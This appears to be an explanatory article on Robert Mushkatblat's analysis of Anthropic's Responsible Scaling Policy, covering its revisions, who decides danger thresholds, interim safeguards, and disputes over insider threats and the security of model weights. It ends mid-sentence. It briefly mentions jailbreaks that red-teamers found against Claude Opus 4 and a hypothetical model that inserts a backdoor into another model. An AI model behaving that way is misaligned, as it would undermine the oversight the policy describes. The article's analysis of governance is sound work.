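# Robert Mushkatblat on Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

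## The policy and the revision that Mushkatblat examined

Robert Mushkatblat is a software developer and administrator of LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss the dangers of advanced AI, among other topics. He writes there as RobertM and, according to his profile, began working on the site in July 2022. On the Effective Altruism Forum, RobertM lists his employer as Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong.

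In October 2024 Mushkatblat posted a long comment on the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the voluntary policy under which Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, assesses and limits catastrophic risk from its models. Anthropic had just replaced the first version of the policy with version 2.0, and another commenter had argued that the new text left the decisive judgement about danger to the chief executive. Mushkatblat compared the two versions and disagreed. As he read it, version 2.0 did not let the chief executive declare a dangerous model safe at will. He did think that the clause on temporary protections, which Anthropic may use when the required ones are not ready, was slightly worse than its predecessor.

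The comment has about 350 words of Mushkatblat's own, set among long quotations from both versions, and he opened it by acknowledging that he might be misreading either policy or both. It is the only comment on the RSP in *All of RobertM's Comments + Replies* between autumn 2024 and early 2025; his others from those months deal with forum moderation, website bugs, a California AI bill and the long-run future. More recently he has written about AI governance, including whether antitrust law would stop the leading laboratories from slowing down together. No second comment by him on the RSP has come to light, so his view of the later versions is unknown.

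### How the policy works

Anthropic published version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. It addressed catastrophic risks, meaning cases where an AI model directly causes large-scale devastation. These included both deliberate misuse, such as using a model to build a biological weapon, and models acting on their own in ways their designers never intended.

The policy centres on AI Safety Levels (ASLs), numbered sets of security and deployment safeguards that become stricter as models become more capable. Anthropic modelled them loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. ASL-1 is for very basic systems such as chess programs. In October 2024 all of Anthropic's models operated under ASL-2, which the company equated with current best practice in the industry. ASL-3 requires much stronger protection of a model's weights,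 the learned numbers that make up the model, because anyone who copies them has the model. It also requires tighter control over use, including monitoring and red-teaming, in which testers try to get dangerous help from the model. Anthropic had not yet written ASL-4 in 2023, but it promised to do so before it reached ASL-3.

The if-then commitment, a promise to take a stated protective step if a stated condition is met, ties the levels to decisions. Under version 1.0, the condition was a dangerous ability. A model counted as ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of autonomous replication, the ability to copy itself and keep itself running without human help. Anthropic set the replication threshold at success on half of a class of tasks that would each take a human expert two to eight hours. The protective step was to put the ASL-3 safeguards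 in place. If Anthropic could not do that in time, it promised to pause the scaling of its models or delay the deployment of new ones until its safeguards had caught up. This promise drew the most attention because keeping it could cost the company a great deal.

For the promise to work, the tests have to detect a dangerous ability before a model fully develops it. Version 1.0 therefore included a safety buffer. Anthropic would test a model each time its "effective compute" grew fourfold (effective compute combines raw computing power with gains from better algorithms). It would also test every three months to catch improvements made after training. It aimed for the tests to trigger at about one sixth of the effective compute at which danger was expected to begin. If a model fell just short of triggering one test, its effective compute would grow at most fourfold before the next. It would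 then trigger that test while still below the expected danger level, giving Anthropic time to stop.

All of these commitments were voluntary. Anthropic's board could change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees who could elect some of the board's members.

### What version 2.0 changed

Version 2.0 took effect on 15 October 2024. Anthropic presented it as more flexible than the first version and said it was keeping its core commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the company's reason for each major change.

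In version 1.0, "ASL-3" could mean either a kind of model or the safeguards that such a model needed. In the revision, Anthropic used the term only for safeguards and introduced two new terms. A Capability Threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a model needs stronger protections, called Required Safeguards. Anthropic wanted to tie safeguards to particular abilities instead of whole classes of model.

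There were two thresholds at first. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a comparison of the two versions that another forum member posted at the time, reproduces their definitions. A model reaches the first threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Assessors compare what an attacker with money and up to a year could do using the model to what the same attacker could do using the online resources of 2023. A model that reaches this threshold must meet the ASL-3 standards for both security and deployment.

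The second threshold, on AI research and development, was new. A model reaches it if it can fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic, or if it causes "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress, which Anthropic defined as two years' worth of progress in one. To put a rough figure on this, the company estimated that from 2018 to 2024 the computing power used to train leading models had grown about 4.2-fold a year, while better algorithms had added a factor of 2.8 and improvements after training a factor of perhaps 3. Multiplied together, these give growth in effective compute of about 35-fold a year. Two years of such growth in one would be 35 × 35, or about 1,200-fold, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000. Crossing this threshold triggers only the security half of ASL-3. Anthropic worried that AI that speeds up AI research could advance faster than the company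 could evaluate it. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* raises the practical difficulty that nobody can observe effective compute directly, and that by the time a 1,000-fold rise over the past year shows up, the current pace will already be faster than that.

Anthropic changed autonomous replication from a trigger into a "checkpoint", which a model reaches when it can do a wide range of software engineering tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. This is close to the test in version 1.0, but reaching it now requires much less of Anthropic. At the checkpoint, Anthropic tests further, including for the full research threshold, and describes the safeguards for that threshold in more detail. It also aims to have met the ASL-3 security standard by then, or to be close to it. Anthropic said it had set the old trigger to have some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats, and that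 it no longer believed these abilities called for ASL-3 at the levels it had first considered. That may well be right, but the change still loosens the policy, because a binding requirement became a goal. The commenter whom Mushkatblat answered also objected to this change, but Mushkatblat did not address it in his reply.

Version 2.0 also changed how Anthropic tests for danger. Instead of specifying tests in advance, it requires Anthropic to make an affirmative case that a model is far enough below a threshold. Anthropic sets out this case in a Capability Report, along with test results and deployment recommendations. In a parallel report, it argues that its safeguards are adequate. The company explained that fixed tests can miss new risks or trigger too early, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one in advance. It also expected that gathering the evidence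 in one place would give decision-makers a fuller picture and make outside criticism easier to obtain. The reports go to the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of carrying out the policy. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, took over that post from Sam McCandlish when version 2.0 appeared.

The revision kept the fourfold rule but lengthened the interval between comprehensive assessments from three months to six. Anthropic said the shorter interval had led teams to prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing. The new wording left a small gap. Anthropic committed to checking "routinely" whether a comprehensive assessment was due, and *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* points out that a company checking every two months could check at five and a half months, find that none was due, and not check again until seven and a half months. An Anthropic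 employee replied that the policy did commit the company to an assessment at least every six months. The critic agreed that this was surely the intention but still objected to the wording.

Version 1.0 called for testers to spend about 1% of the training cost on drawing out a model's hidden abilities, and it set the sixfold buffer. Version 2.0 drops both numerical rules. It calls for testers instead to match the effort a real adversary would make and to estimate informally how much further a model might improve. Anthropic considered the science of evaluation too immature to say exactly how large the buffer should be.

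These changes look different beside the company's review of its own first year under the policy. Anthropic (2026) lists four places where it had fallen short of version 1.0:

- It completed its latest round of evaluations three days after the three-month limit.
- It replaced the placeholder tests for autonomy without updating the policy, which on one reading of an ambiguous passage it should have done.
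- Some evaluations left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.
- In one domain it had not designed the evaluations to establish the sixfold buffer.

Anthropic judged that each lapse posed minimal risk, and concluded that it needed a more flexible policy and better tracking of its compliance. The first and last lapses correspond to rules that version 2.0 relaxed or removed. Anthropic may have learned which rules were unworkable, or it may have rewritten rules that it had found hard to keep. The first reading is more natural because the lapses were minor, though a voluntary policy gives outsiders little means of telling which is right. On the third lapse, *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* rejects the company's claim that it was unlikely to have seriously underestimated its models. An Anthropic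 employee answered that the underestimation had been significant, but that the models were so far from the thresholds that better testing would probably not have changed the result.

The requirements for ASL-3 became more general. Anthropic dropped much of the older list of specific measures and instead described what the safeguards must achieve and how it would check them, so that it could adapt as its understanding improved. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* grants that nobody can fix the right measures far in advance, but objects that a policy written this way would not constrain a company that cared little about the risk. It argues that the policy's value therefore depends heavily on the quality of the procedures around it, which it finds thin, and it calls for strong outside auditing.

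Anthropic also widened the circumstances in which it might relax its rules. In version 1.0, it expected to loosen them substantially only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. A footnote in version 2.0 covers a more ordinary case. If another developer passes, or is about to pass, a Capability Threshold without equivalent protections, Anthropic might lower its Required Safeguards, reasoning that its models would then add little to the total risk. It would then acknowledge the overall level of danger and press the US government to regulate.

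### Later versions

Anthropic has revised the policy seven times since the version that Mushkatblat read:

- **2.1 (31 March 2025):** Anthropic added a CBRN threshold for help to moderately resourced state programmes and split the AI research threshold in two.
- **2.2 (14 May 2025):** It excluded sophisticated insiders, as well as all state-compromised ones, from the threats that ASL-3 security must withstand.
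- **3.0 (24 February 2026):** It rewrote the whole policy.
- **3.1 (2 April 2026):** It clarified the AI research threshold and stated that it may pause development even when the policy does not require it.
- **3.2 (29 April 2026):** It gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports and to approve the reviewers.
- **3.3 (26 May 2026):** It revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons and the rules for reporting on individual models between regular reports.
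- **3.4 (8 July 2026):** It revised the AI research threshold again and undertook to disclose, at a high level, where it redacts its public risk reports.

Version 2.2 was the shortest of these changes. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, pointed out that Anthropic had made it about a week before announcing that its ASL-3 protections were in place, and accused the company of quietly weakening its requirements at the last minute so that it could meet them. Anthropic said the dangers behind ASL-3 did not warrant protection against such insiders. It argued that the CBRN threat came from large numbers of people gaining access to an unguarded model, and that the few employees able to steal one hardly changed the risk.

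## Who decides that a model is below a danger threshold

Mushkatblat was answering a commenter who thought version 2.0 was far worse than the policy it replaced. The commenter was probably aysja, a LessWrong user who made the same argument against version 1.0 in other comments, using some of the same phrases.

The commenter had understood version 1.0 as an attempt to draw red lines. If a model passed certain tests, Anthropic would pause and build new safeguards. Even those lines looked doubtful, because Anthropic had reserved the right to decide afterwards that a test had been too cautious. Version 2.0 seemed to remove them altogether. Employees would design and run tests as they went along and collect the results in a Capability Report. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and Jared Kaplan, the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), would then use their personal judgement to decide whether the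 model was dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards.

The commenter saw a severe conflict of interest in this, because a chief executive has strong reasons to release a model when holding it back might endanger the company. Amodei had put the chance of AI going catastrophically wrong for human civilisation at 10 to 25 per cent. The commenter also asked why Anthropic needed more flexibility after a year of running the policy, when it presumably knew more about the risk than before.

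### Whether version 1.0 fixed its tests in advance

Mushkatblat, posting as RobertM, first disputed the contrast between the old tests and the new ones. He wrote that Version 1.0 did not fully specify any evaluation, and that nothing in it suggested Anthropic would design its evaluations before a training run. He was not sure the commenter had meant the second point.

The test for autonomous replication largely supports his claim, though version 1.0 was more definite than his wording suggests. IAPS's *Responsible Scaling*, a think tank's comparison of company policies with British government guidance, quotes the threshold as passing at least 50% of the tasks, with one success in ten attempts counting as a pass. IAPS objected that this threshold is hard to translate into a level of risk to society.

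The 50% figure was exact, but it was much less clear which tasks it applied to, and participants argued over this at length in the comments on *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*. Zach Stein-Perlman, who wrote that post, had accused Anthropic of misdescribing its own rule. The company's evaluation report on its model Claude 3 Opus had treated the 50% score as only a "yellow line", whereas he read version 1.0 as making it the ASL-3 threshold itself. An Anthropic employee who had worked on the policy explained that the company uses "red line" for the level at which a model definitely has the dangerous ability, and "yellow line" for the lower score at which testers can no longer rule that ability out. Stein-Perlman answered that version 1.0 did not allow this distinction.

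Another participant then pointed out that Anthropic had referred to "the tasks" in the body of version 1.0, as if there were a fixed list, but had described only a class of tasks in the appendix. On this reading, the threshold was success on half of the tasks in the class, and the five tasks Anthropic used were only a sample. Stein-Perlman accepted the point and withdrew his accusation.

The same participant noticed that five tasks give an unreliable warning. Suppose a model can pass 60% of the tasks in the class, which puts it over the threshold, and testers draw five at random. The model avoids the trigger if it passes two or fewer, which has a probability of 0.4⁵ + 5 × 0.6 × 0.4⁴ + 10 × 0.6² × 0.4³, or about 32%. A model exactly at 50% would avoid the trigger half the time. The one-in-ten rule makes the trigger more likely, because it counts tasks that the model usually fails as passed.

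Mushkatblat was therefore right that Anthropic had not settled its tests in advance. It had set a pass mark for one of them, but dropped that mark in version 2.0 of the policy.

### What the executives rule on

Mushkatblat's second correction concerned the chief executive's power. He read section 3.3 of version 2.0, "Capability Decision", as allowing Amodei and the RSO only to approve or reject a report that already argues that a model does not cross a threshold.

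The procedure starts with a comprehensive assessment. In it, Anthropic must show that the model is unlikely to reach any Capability Threshold, even if a moderately resourced group later improves it with widely accessible techniques. This takes four steps:

1. Anthropic makes a compelling case that it has identified the most likely and most serious routes to harm, and that it has left out none that carries substantial risk.
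2. It runs tests that give strong evidence that the model lacks the necessary skills. It also explains the results and checks that they do not come from a flaw in the test.
3. It shows that researchers with the resources of a realistic attacker cannot get sufficiently useful results from the model. They work on a version without safety training, which might otherwise hide an ability.
4. It makes an informal forecast of how much better the model might do by the next round of testing.

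Anthropic sets out the result in the Capability Report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) "make the ultimate determination" on whether Anthropic has sufficiently established that the model is unlikely to reach the threshold, and they decide any questions about deployment. If they choose to deploy the model, they first share their decision, the report and any feedback on it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. A model judged to be below the threshold stays under ASL-2, but if it is only just below, the RSO may also restrict further training until the ASL-3 measures are in place.

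If Anthropic cannot make a convincing case that a model is below the threshold, its executives have no report to approve, and the company must act as though the model has crossed it. It then upgrades to the ASL-3 safeguards and checks that the model does not need ASL-4. In a footnote, Anthropic says it expects that it could treat models this way for a substantial period even when they are not demonstrably close to a threshold, because it cannot rule out the risk to its satisfaction. Mushkatblat did not quote this footnote, but it is the best support for his reading.

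Mushkatblat noted that the Safeguards Decision in section 4.3, which applies to a model that needs ASL-3 protection, works in the same way. Anthropic writes a Safeguards Report for each Required Safeguard, arguing that it has met the standard. For deployment, it has to show, among other things, that attackers with realistic access are highly unlikely to consistently get seriously dangerous help from the model, and that it will find and fix breaches promptly. For security, it has to show that it can withstand most attackers' attempts to steal the model's weights. The same two executives make the final determination, inform the board and the trust, and re-approve the safeguards at least once a year. If Anthropic cannot show that its safeguards are good enough, it restricts deployment and further scaling. Mushkatblat thought the executives could approve interim measures without such a report.

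Mushkatblat concluded that under version 2.0 of the policy, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had gained only the option of a veto after the responsible team had already decided that the model was below the threshold. He therefore concluded that the new version did not open a "gigantic hole" by letting Amodei press an "all clear" button.

### A model that passes three tasks out of five

The two versions would differ, for example, on a new model that passes three of five autonomy tasks, each in at least one of ten attempts.

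Under version 1.0, three out of five is 60%, so the model triggers the 50% rule. As aysja pointed out, if safeguards are not ready, Anthropic pauses training and analyses "whether the evaluation was overly conservative" or whether the model really is close to the next level of risk. If Anthropic decides the test was too cautious, training can presumably resume. Otherwise, the company has to put the ASL-3 safeguards in place before resuming.

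Under version 2.0, the same score does not trigger ASL-3 by itself. Because Anthropic had turned the autonomy test into a checkpoint, the result leads to further testing for the AI research threshold and becomes part of the evidence in the Capability Report. There are then three possible outcomes:

- The testers cannot show that the model falls short of automating an entry-level researcher's job. Anthropic must treat it as having crossed the threshold and meet the ASL-3 security standard.
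- The testers argue that a few hours of software engineering is still far from a researcher's whole job, and the executives approve the report. The model stays under ASL-2.
- The testers make the same argument, but the executives reject it. Anthropic did not spell out what follows in section 3.3. The natural reading is that it has failed to make the required case, so it must treat the model as having crossed the threshold.

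Two models with the same score could therefore end up under different safeguards. This may be sensible, since a full assessment draws on much more evidence than five tasks. But an outsider who learned the score could no longer tell from it what Anthropic was required to do next. Under version 1.0, they could at least have expected a pause and an analysis if the safeguards were not ready.

The commenter accepted both of Mushkatblat's corrections, retracted those parts of the original comment, and apologised for having read the policy quickly while on holiday. The commenter still objected that Anthropic had weakened the "if" in its if-then commitments. In version 1.0, the company had at least aimed for conditions that depended on the results of specific tests, whereas now the condition depended on an opaque internal process that it had largely left undescribed. The commenter believed that Anthropic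 had in practice been "crudely eyeballing the risk" all along, but found it disappointing that the company had written so much subjectivity into the policy.

The commenter also disliked the new language, such as the phrase "unable to make the required showing", which seemed to be a euphemism for "might be terribly dangerous". Anthropic had also promised to explain why its tests gave the results they did. The commenter thought this was mostly impossible, because nobody yet knows why models behave as they do on most such tests.

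"Largely undescribed" is a little harsh, given the four steps of the assessment. But those steps depend on words such as "compelling", "strong" and "sufficiently", and Anthropic decides what those words mean in each case.

### How independent the report is

Stein-Perlman made a similar complaint that did not depend on the claims the commenter retracted. He wrote in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* that the protocol for these decisions "isn't much more than CEO and RSO decide".

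His description and Mushkatblat's both fit the text, and which is more accurate depends on who writes the report. If the writers are free to follow the evidence, the chief executive's veto can only make the outcome more cautious. If they answer to him, the report may already reflect what he wants.

In section 3.3, Anthropic writes that "we will compile" the report, without naming who will write it or including a rule to protect them from pressure by the executives. The phrase "ultimate determination" also suggests that the executives have more than a veto, with the team only making a recommendation. Mushkatblat described the team as having "already decided" the matter, but the text gives it less authority than that.

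Under version 2.1 of the policy, published five months after the version Mushkatblat read, the RSO oversees the policy's implementation, including whether it has enough resources. The RSO also approves the relevant training and deployment decisions, handles reports of noncompliance and makes judgement calls on how to interpret the policy. The same executive therefore supervises the process that produces the report, helps to judge the report and interprets the standard for judging it.

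Version 2.1 includes some checks. Anthropic shares summaries of the reports with its regular staff, and a minimally redacted version with a smaller group who might spot technical problems. It also asks internal teams familiar with the work for feedback. Staff can report noncompliance anonymously, although these reports go to the RSO. The board and the trust learn of a decision to deploy before it takes effect, but section 3.3 gives them no vote on it. If the board objected, it would have to use its ordinary powers over management. Outside experts have an even weaker role. Anthropic seeks their feedback mainly to improve its future methods, and commits only to "likely" seeking it before a high-stakes decision.

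One forum user argued that evaluators should be ordinary employees with as much to lose as anyone else, rather than separate from the company, because a warning that might cost them money would be more credible and colleagues would be more likely to respect it. aysja thought this was backwards, and that an evaluator should estimate the risk objectively and the company should then take steps it had preferably set in advance, so that how loyal the evaluator seemed made no difference. aysja also quoted Nick Joseph of Anthropic, who had accepted that the policy left a lot open to interpretation and relied on employees to apply it in good faith.

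Good faith may not be enough when the evidence is ambiguous. If a model inserts a backdoor into another model, aysja argued, some employees will see a danger, while others will see a fluke or a system too incompetent to pose a threat. A long enough pause could kill the company, so there is a strong incentive to choose the milder interpretation. This can happen without a chief executive overruling anyone. Mushkatblat's reading addresses the charge that Amodei could clear a model without seeing a case for its safety. It responds less well to the worry that the authors and the executives might share an optimism because they all work for the company that wants to release the model.

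### The burden of proof in practice: Claude Opus 4

The affirmative case is supposed to help with this kind of ambiguity, because doubt counts against the model. In May 2025, seven months after Mushkatblat's comment, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 safeguards without having determined that the model needed them. He is not known to have commented on that decision.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains the company's reasoning. Its previous leading model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was far enough below the threshold for CBRN weapons to stay under ASL-2, but it had improved somewhat on proxy tasks for biological weapons work. Anthropic therefore decided to apply the stronger ASL-3 safeguards to its next most advanced model, even if it had not yet established that they were necessary. It wanted to have them ready before it needed them, and to start finding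 their faults.

Claude Opus 4 did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on some of the CBRN tasks, including tasks about acquiring viruses. Some outside red-teamers reported that it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested before. Anthropic concluded only that it could not rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, and it kept evaluating the model after release. If it found that the model was below the threshold, it might return the model to ASL-2. Claude Sonnet 4 improved less and did not come near the levels that worried the company.

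A policy that required ASL-3 only after a model was shown to reach the danger threshold might have let Anthropic release Opus 4 under ASL-2 while the evaluation continued. Under section 3.3, which Anthropic had carried over into version 2.1 almost word for word, doubt about whether the model was below the threshold was enough to require ASL-3. The outcome fits Mushkatblat's account of the procedure, since nobody had to prove that the model was dangerous and the executives did not declare it safe on weak evidence.

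The Opus 4 decision is weaker evidence of what Anthropic would do if caution required a larger sacrifice. Anthropic had decided on the stronger safeguards in advance and had them ready at launch. The main new protection was a set of classifiers, programs that monitor the model's inputs and outputs and block help with biological weapons. Anthropic expected these to add only moderate computing costs. It could therefore release Opus 4 whichever side of the ASL-3 threshold the model was on, without having to choose between safety and releasing on time.

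Anthropic also judged for itself whether the safeguards were good enough. It matched its measures to each of the seven criteria in the deployment standard and said it believed they made the model robust to persistent misuse. It acknowledged that red-teamers had found a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks (ways around a model's protections), but said it had found remedies for them. It added that the first version of the safeguards would almost certainly not be perfect.

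## What happens when required safeguards are missing

Anthropic had its ASL-3 safeguards ready when it released Claude Opus 4, but a future model might need safeguards before the company can build them. Mushkatblat thought version 2.0 of the policy dealt with this case slightly worse than version 1.0 had.

The clause he meant, in section 6.2, lets the chief executive and the RSO approve interim measures when Anthropic determines that a model requires ASL-3 safeguards but cannot put them in place immediately. These measures must give "the same level of assurance" as the ASL-3 standard but be faster or simpler to set up. For a model in use, Anthropic might block some responses, pass questions in a dangerous field to a less capable model, or make its automated monitoring more sensitive. To prevent theft, it might store the model's weights on an isolated network that serves no other purpose.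 The executives share their plan with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. According to a footnote, if several options are safe enough, Anthropic will choose the one that changes least for customers.

Mushkatblat thought the clause was meant for cases where the executives had mistakenly accepted a model as below the threshold and it later turned out to need ASL-3 safeguards.

The clause is broader than that, applying in "any scenario" where a model needs safeguards that are not ready, including when a new model fails its first assessment. It is less clear whether Anthropic could release such a model under interim measures. Section 6.1 lets it deploy a model if the model is far enough below the thresholds or the ASL-3 safeguards are in place, and interim measures satisfy neither condition. The wording in Section 6.2 about withdrawing and later redeploying a model also fits one that customers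 already use. Mushkatblat's reading is therefore plausible for deployment, but it is too narrow for security because someone could steal a new model's weights before its release.

### The comparison with version 1.0

Mushkatblat worried that the clause allowed "more or less indefinite deployment" of a model that needed ASL-3 safeguards. He saw no provision for what Anthropic would do if the ASL-3 standard itself proved intractable.

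He compared this with a passage in version 1.0 about models whose full capabilities testing had failed to draw out. If a deployed model proved able to pass the ASL-3 evaluations, Anthropic promised to stop deploying it to new customers and check existing uses for risks serious enough to count as a safety emergency. In an emergency, it would quickly add the minimum safeguards needed to keep serving existing customers responsibly. The emergency would also merit a detailed post-mortem and a policy change to prevent a recurrence. Anthropic expected that, because of the sixfold safety buffer, it would rarely have to withdraw a model.

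Mushkatblat thought the two versions had much the same immediate effect, but that version 1.0 had at least mentioned a post-mortem and a policy change. The provisions differ more than he suggested.

| | Version 1.0 | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| New customers | Anthropic stops deploying the model to them | No separate rule |
| Existing customers | Anthropic checks for serious risks and, in an emergency, adds the minimum safeguards needed | Anthropic adds measures that give the same assurance as ASL-3 |
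| If those measures fall short | No set response, though Anthropic expects withdrawal to be rare | Anthropic withdraws the model or deletes its weights |
| Afterwards | Post-mortem and policy change if there was an emergency | No separate rule |

Version 1.0 was stricter about new customers, which Mushkatblat didn't mention, but version 2.0 requires more protection for everyone still using the model. The added protection matters because Anthropic had also dropped the sixfold buffer, so it could no longer assume that a model it had misjudged was still some way from being dangerous. "Slightly worse" fairly describes how the company would learn from its mistakes, but it is harder to defend as a description of the protection itself.

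### If the ASL-3 standard proves intractable

Mushkatblat did not discuss the two provisions that follow interim measures in section 6.2, and they answer part of his objection.

Under the policy, if Anthropic cannot find interim measures that reduce the risk enough, it must impose stronger restrictions. If the problem is with deployment, it withdraws the model and replaces it with one below the Capability Threshold until it can meet the ASL-3 deployment standard. If the problem is with security, it deletes the model's weights. Anthropic expected to need these steps only rarely.

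Under the second provision, Anthropic may not train a model at least as capable as the one that needs ASL-3 security until it has implemented that security standard and established that the standard is sufficient. It monitors new models during training and pauses training if one reaches that level of capability.

Version 2.0 covers the case where ASL-3 is out of reach and nothing else is good enough, but not the case where interim measures work and the full standard is never met. It sets no deadline for meeting the full standard, and the yearly re-approval in section 4.3 applies only to ASL-3 safeguards that the executives have already approved. The training rule would give Anthropic a reason to finish its security work but not its protections against misuse, because a footnote says that meeting the security standard alone is enough for training to continue. Anthropic could therefore keep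 serving one model under interim measures for years while training its successors.

How much this matters depends on whether the interim measures are as good as ASL-3. If Anthropic cannot build a filter that reliably tells a virology student from someone trying to make a weapon, it could block every question about dangerous viruses. That might be just as safe, but it would make the model useless to the student, so the company would have a commercial reason to develop a better filter. But the executives might instead approve a weaker measure, wrongly believing it to be equivalent. For the full standard they need a Safeguards Report with an argument for each criterion, while under section 6.2 they only have to approve a plan and share it. A mistaken judgement could last a long time if nobody has to review it.

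Mushkatblat was right that the clause could allow indefinite deployment, although he understated Anthropic's provisions for failure. Anthropic carried section 6.2 into version 2.1 unchanged, and then into 2.2, so the gap remained until February 2026.

### Whether Anthropic kept its commitments

Mushkatblat has no known position on what happens when required safeguards are missing. His October 2024 comment is about what the policy requires, and he did not discuss whether Anthropic was following it.

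The late evaluations and unclear rules about placeholder tests that Anthropic admitted that month were mostly procedural lapses. The weak elicitation it also admitted (the failure to draw out everything a model could do) is closer to Mushkatblat's concern, since version 1.0's passage on under-tested models was written to address the harm this can cause. Anthropic said an internal report had disclosed the missing techniques and that the company had begun to track such gaps systematically. Since it did not think it had seriously underestimated its models, it had no reason to stop taking new customers.

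In May 2025, Anthropic widened the insider exemption in its ASL-3 security standard, which had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2 of the policy distinguished insiders by their access to "systems that process model weights". Anthropic still promised robust controls against basic insiders, who have no such access, but the standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders, who have it or can request it for a limited time, even if no state was involved.

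Greenblatt objected that nobody outside the company knew how many employees this covered. It might be a large share of the technical staff if it included everyone who could work with the weights other than through a tightly restricted interface. Anthropic still promised to be highly protected against organised cybercrime, but criminals often get in by hacking an employee and using that person's access. The change also took away an easy internal check. Security-minded employees can judge the company's defences by asking how easily they could steal the weights, but the answer means less if the policy no longer covers those employees.

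Mushkatblat also disputed Anthropic's view that the dangers behind ASL-3 did not call for protection against such insiders. He replied that ASL-3 security has to be adequate for models right up to the ASL-4 threshold. For AI research, he thought this might mean models that sped up progress about fivefold, which less careful developers and hostile states would badly want to steal.

The timing suggested to Greenblatt that Anthropic's security for Opus 4 had met the new standard but not the old one. If so, section 6.2 would have applied for a few days, and Anthropic would have needed temporary measures until it changed the policy. Greenblatt acknowledged that it might have taken such measures. For example, it could have used protections that were too burdensome to keep up, or deleted all copies of the weights outside secure storage. He objected that outsiders had to take the company's word for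 it. He did not think a short period of weaker security for Opus 4 was very dangerous in itself, and he thought most other companies had worse policies.

Public evidence doesn't settle whether Anthropic was out of compliance. But Greenblatt's suspicion suggests another answer to Mushkatblat's question about an intractable standard. Anthropic can change the standard instead of running a model on interim measures indefinitely or withdrawing it.

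### Who counts as an insider

Six months later the new wording caused another dispute. In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, Oliver Habryka (2025) argued that Anthropic could not be protecting its models from the companies whose data centres it used. Habryka runs Lightcone Infrastructure, where Mushkatblat works, but Mushkatblat is not known to have taken a side.

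Habryka noted that the attackers ASL-3 security must withstand include corporate espionage teams. Because customers can use Claude through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services in many regions, he inferred that copies of its weights were in many of those companies' data centres. If a senior executive at one of these companies ordered a theft, the company's team would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines. Habryka thought a competent team could then extract the weights without much difficulty. As evidence, he cited a paper in which Anthropic described the measures needed to protect against such physical attacks, and said that most of them were not yet standard practice.

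Mushkatblat argued that Anthropic had promised more than it was doing, though he did not think its choice was especially reckless. He estimated about a 6% chance that any of the three companies would consider such a theft worth attempting in the next year.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied its ASL-3 protections in every environment where it deployed its models and had made no exceptions for cloud providers. He could not discuss particular partners. Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, said instead that the attack was outside the policy's scope because of the insider exemption. He pointed to a definition by the US cybersecurity agency CISA that seemed to support a broad reading of "insider". He also doubted that these companies had teams whose job was to steal from their partners.

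Habryka answered that almost everyone he had asked took "insiders" to mean people who worked at Anthropic. He estimated that the exemption would cover 2,000 to 3,000 people on Karnofsky's reading, whereas he and others had expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at the partner companies had authorised access to the weights.

In version 2.2, the test is access to the systems that process the weights, which a data-centre manager might well have without permission to touch the weights themselves. Karnofsky said he had been thinking of people with authorised access to the weights and, even after asking around, was not sure why the policy put it differently. The word "authorised" changed the argument because, on his understanding, data-centre staff without that authorisation were still among the attackers Anthropic had to resist. He believed Anthropic was highly protected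 against them, though he added that this was not his decision and he did not know all the details.

Another participant pointed out that Amazon had designed its Nitro servers so that its own staff could not read customers' data, and that the security firm NCC Group had found no gaps in this protection. Habryka replied that attackers with unlimited access to hardware had a long record of breaking such systems. Outsiders could not resolve this technical disagreement without knowing how Anthropic's partners had set up their machines. Habryka had the better case on the wording, since Karnofsky's interpretation depended on a distinction that was not in the text.

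Karnofsky said he would push for the next version to be clearer. He had also come to think that the policy's level of detail was probably a mistake, because nobody could know so far in advance which measures would reduce risk most.

### Version 3.0

In earlier versions of the policy, Anthropic promised to keep the risk from its own models at an acceptable level whatever other developers did. But in the February 2026 rewrite, it argued that a company that paused alone might make the world less safe, because developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

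Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally. How much difference this separation makes depends on the danger.

Not much changes for models that could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic will keep protections at least as strong as its existing ASL-3 ones, including classifiers and controls on who may bypass them. It also expects to meet the industry recommendation, but does not guarantee it.

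The change is greatest for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. Version 2.2 required at least ASL-4 security for such models, which was meant to stop theft by hostile states. Version 3.0 makes comparable security a recommendation for the industry. A developer should make a strong argument that using the model or stealing its weights will not make even users backed by leading states much more likely to cause a catastrophe. It should also show that its own staff, up to the chief executive, cannot misuse the model, and that the model is unlikely to cause catastrophic harm on its own. Anthropic itself plans to run ambitious security research projects, log all critical AI development work, test its models' behaviour and publish the findings. These steps may all be useful, but completing a research project on security is a much weaker condition than having that security in place.

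Much of what still binds Anthropic is about disclosure:

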